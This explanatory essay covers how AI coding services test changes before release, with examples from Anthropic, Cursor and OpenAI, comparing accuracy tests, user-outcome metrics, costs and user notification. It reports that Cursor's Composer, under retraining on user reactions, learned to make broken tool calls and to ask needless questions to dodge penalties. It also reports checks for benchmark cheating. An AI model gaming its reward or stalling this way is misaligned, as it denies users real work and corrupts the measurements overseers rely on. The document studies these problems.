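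Anthropic's first round of remedies did not prevent the faults of 2026. In an online discussion of Anthropic's account, one user asked why the production evaluations promised in September had missed both the prompt change and the history bug. Anthropic doesn't explain this directly in its account. A likely reason is that the faults were in Claude Code's own prompt and software, so tests of the model servers could pass while the product got worse. The later promises would cover that gap if Anthropic keeps them.

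Gradual release can also miss faults. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small "canary" groups before the 2025 faults, but this did not expose the problem. The misrouting was rare at first and became more common only after Anthropic later changed how it spread traffic. A small release can't reveal a fault that depends on full traffic, so the test tasks have to keep running after everyone has the change.

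Nobody has published how many changes these gates have blocked, or how many confirmed regressions still get through. A company could measure its own gate by submitting versions with known faults, such as a model with a coarser cache or a harness that drops its history, without telling the people who run the tests. Kaplan did something similar by including two model versions with known losses. If the gate misses half the planted faults, it will probably miss many real ones.

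### Which measure should decide

Coding-tool makers give some of the best arguments for letting user outcomes decide. Nate Schmidt, who evaluates models at Cursor, says scores on public benchmarks stopped matching developers' opinions of the models. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how Cursor built its own test in response. One task consists of an error report and the word "fix". Another has a prompt that misidentifies the broken part of the program, to test whether the model objects. Anthropic published the account to promote a model that did well on the test, but Schmidt's complaint about benchmarks is common.

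Even so, Heule and Katz argue that the best benchmarks "only approximate real usage". They run A/B tests of the harness and track the "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code that remains in the user's project after a fixed time. They also have a language model read users' replies for signs that they are probably satisfied, such as starting on the next feature, or probably not, such as pasting in an error message. In one A/B test, a more expensive model for summarising long sessions made almost no difference, so Cursor dropped the idea. An offline test that scored summaries on faithfulness might have led Cursor to pay for the more expensive model even though it barely helped users.

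These measures are better than a thumbs-up because they depend on what people do with the work, but they still miss some mistakes. Code that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year stays in a project and counts as a success until somebody notices the error. *Evaluation-First* points out that in a large project the Keep Rate may partly reflect how much attention users have to spare. It also notes that Cursor hasn't published the rates or the size of its experiments.

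A model can learn to exploit such measures as well. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. At one stage the training ignored examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking needless questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Retraining caused both problems, and an ordinary serving change doesn't train the model on users' reactions. But a team that keeps editing a prompt until the Keep Rate rises could get a weaker version of the same effect.

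Differences in speed also make the results harder to interpret. Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits survived 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But the new version was also 10.3% faster, which could account for some of the improvement in users' reactions.

Cursor uses both offline tests and user outcomes to evaluate changes, which it calls "a hybrid online-offline eval process". Each new version of Composer must show no significant regression on Cursor's test suites before release. Test results and user outcomes sometimes agree. For example, Cursor reports that a new search method raised its agent's accuracy by 12.5%, and that users kept more code and made fewer dissatisfied requests.

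The evidence that offline and online measures agree across models is less clear. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) gives approximate values from a chart that Cursor uses to argue that they do. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 score highest offline (63.9 and 58.2), ahead of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 (55.3 and 51.2). On the online measure, where lower is better, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 do worst (40.4 and 43.1, compared with 29.4 for Haiku 4.5 and 37.9 for Sonnet 4.5). This is the opposite of what Cursor argues, but the article may have misread the chart, so these values can't establish whether the two measures agree.

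Kübler and colleagues make the case for accuracy tests. Their method can detect losses far too small for users to notice reliably, and it limits how often a harmless change fails the test. However, a test can't detect damage that its tasks never trigger. That is a good reason to write better tasks, but not to dismiss a loss on relevant tasks because users didn't report it.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports giving experts a veto, but nobody has published how often testers' objections turn out to be wrong. A company could find out by having testers record their verdicts before they see any scores, then comparing those verdicts with what happened after release. Until then, it would be sensible to delay a launch for more tests when an expert objects, and not to excuse a failed test because someone liked the model.

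A short accuracy test is worth running even on a change that engineers believe they have proved harmless, because it takes little effort and could catch a mistake in the proof or its assumptions. Some engineers would put the effort into checking the code instead. Mike Hearn and Theorem Labs both argued that direct tests of the sampling code would have caught Anthropic's top-k bug. If such tests could prove that new code gives the same results as the old, there would be little point in testing the model's behaviour again. Thinking Machines showed that engineers can make outputs exactly repeatable, so this is possible for some changes, though it slows the model down. In most production systems, rounding makes small differences inevitable, and someone has to decide which are harmless. Even a change that should not affect quality in theory can do so in practice. Kaplan tested speculative decoding,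 which should have no effect, and found none on Qwen. On Llama, ratings fell by a small but statistically significant 0.14 points, and Kaplan could not find the cause.

Most of these views are compatible if each measure can block a change for the kind of harm it detects. The hard case is a version that people prefer but that gets more answers wrong. A high win rate should not override a failed accuracy test, because the raters may not have noticed the errors. An operator may still decide that the benefit is worth the loss, but a named person should make that decision after seeing both results.

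### Testing an instruction to be brief

Suppose a company wants its coding agent to follow the length limits Anthropic tried in April 2026, which were 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in the final answer.

Adding an instruction doesn't change the weights or serving code, so the company can skip the numerical comparison. It should first check which models will receive the instruction. Anthropic wrote its instruction because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but the change also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

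Next the company runs the old and new prompts on 2,000 coding tasks with automatic checks. If 130 results change from right to wrong and 70 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by three points, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.2 points. The interval extends past the two-point margin, so the change fails even if users prefer the shorter answers 52% to 48%.

The engineers then test the two limits separately on a new set of 2,000 tasks. If 105 results get worse and 95 get better with only the 100-word limit, the estimated loss is 0.5 points, with an interval from a gain of 0.7 to a loss of 1.7. This version passes, so in this example the limit on text between tool calls is the more likely cause of the regression. Anthropic's account doesn't separate the effects of the two limits.

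Testing one line at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination of lines. Anthropic said its instruction did damage together with other prompt changes. Ten new lines have 1,023 possible combinations, including 45 pairs, which is too many to test. The company should therefore test the whole prompt first, and test its parts only if the whole prompt fails.

The shorter version then goes through agent tasks on the public build, including long repairs in which the agent has to explain an earlier decision. If it passes, the company gives it to a small group of users for a week or two. A preference test is useful at this stage because people may find the answers too curt. The product head can drop the instruction for that reason even if accuracy is unaffected. If the instruction stays, the company announces the change and keeps the old prompt ready.

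### Cost, delay and old test sets

Agent tests are the largest expense. By the calculation that Bjarnason and colleagues used, detecting a three-point difference takes about four runs of each version on 500 tasks, or 4,000 attempts in total. These would cost about $26,000 at the price Cursor lists for Gemini 4 Neon on high effort, and about $192,000 with Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, which costs $48.11 per task. A company that serves its own model pays less than this. It can also save money by stopping as soon as a cheap test fails and by releasing several small changes together, though a failure in a combined release takes longer to trace.

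Testing doesn't have to take long. Cursor collects user data, retrains Composer, runs its test suites and releases a new version in about five hours. To test a session that has been idle for an hour, engineers can move the program's clock forward instead of waiting. A soak period can't be shortened this way, because users need time to encounter problems that nobody foresaw.

Emergency changes need a faster route. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night because the model was already doing harm, and a week of testing would have prolonged that harm. Returning to a version that has already passed the tests should need no new approval. A new emergency edit should get the quick tests immediately and the rest within a few days.

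Test sets go out of date as models eventually solve nearly every task and as answers leak into training data. A task that both versions always solve can't reveal a small loss. Leaked answers matter less when both versions have the same weights, because both were trained on the same answers, but a model could still give a memorized answer after a change that damages its reasoning. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* reports that Cursor regularly replaces its tasks with new ones from real work.

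New tasks have errors of their own. A typical task in Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* warns that large portions of popular agent benchmarks are subtly broken. A task that no version can solve only wastes money, but one that marks correct work as wrong could block a good change or hide a bad one. When Claude Fable 5 did surprisingly well on CursorBench, Schmidt's team read its working on the hardest tasks to make sure it wasn't cheating.

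Replacing tasks also makes new scores incomparable with old ones. Fable 5 scored 72.9% at maximum effort on an earlier CursorBench, and the newer Fable 5.2 scores 61.3% at that setting on version 4.1. The tasks are different, so the lower score doesn't show that the newer model is worse. An operator who changes the test set has to run the old system again on the new tasks. Adding a task after each real failure also helps. *Evaluation-First* suggests doing this within one development cycle when an agent has taken a destructive or unauthorised action.

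### Telling users

Users who know about a change can check their own work, return to an older setting or send difficult tasks elsewhere. OpenAI promised in 2025 to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to describe their known limitations. It has partly kept that promise. OpenAI announced the new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant in its notes in January 2026, but users found the smaller Codex context window that July before OpenAI mentioned it there.

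Anthropic set a useful precedent in September 2025 by listing poor answers as an incident on its public status page, where companies normally report outages. It has since opened an X account, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions to developers.

Live experiments are harder to handle. BriefTea's *Why Claude AI's 'high effort' now feels 'low'* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was running an A/B test in which "high" effort worked like the old "low" for some users of Claude Code. The report is brief, and no public statement from Anthropic confirms it. If it is accurate, two programmers on the same team could have chosen the same setting and received quite different work without knowing it.

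Some secrecy is defensible because people who know they have the cheaper version may rate it lower whatever its quality. An operator can keep the groups secret and still announce the experiment, let professional users opt out, and publish the result afterwards. It should be more cautious about testing a version that has already failed an accuracy test, since people in that group would be given a version known to be less accurate.

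A reasonable rule is to announce any change to the model that answers, the reasoning effort, the context window or the system prompt, along with any change that someone approved despite a failed test. A large service may adjust its code many times a day, so announcing every change would make the important ones hard to notice. The product could also label each answer with a version number that covers these settings. A user whose request to fix a leap-year bug succeeded on Monday and failed on Tuesday could then see whether the settings had changed. Safety filters need an exception because full details could help people evade them, but the operator can still tell a user when a filter has sent a request to a weaker model.
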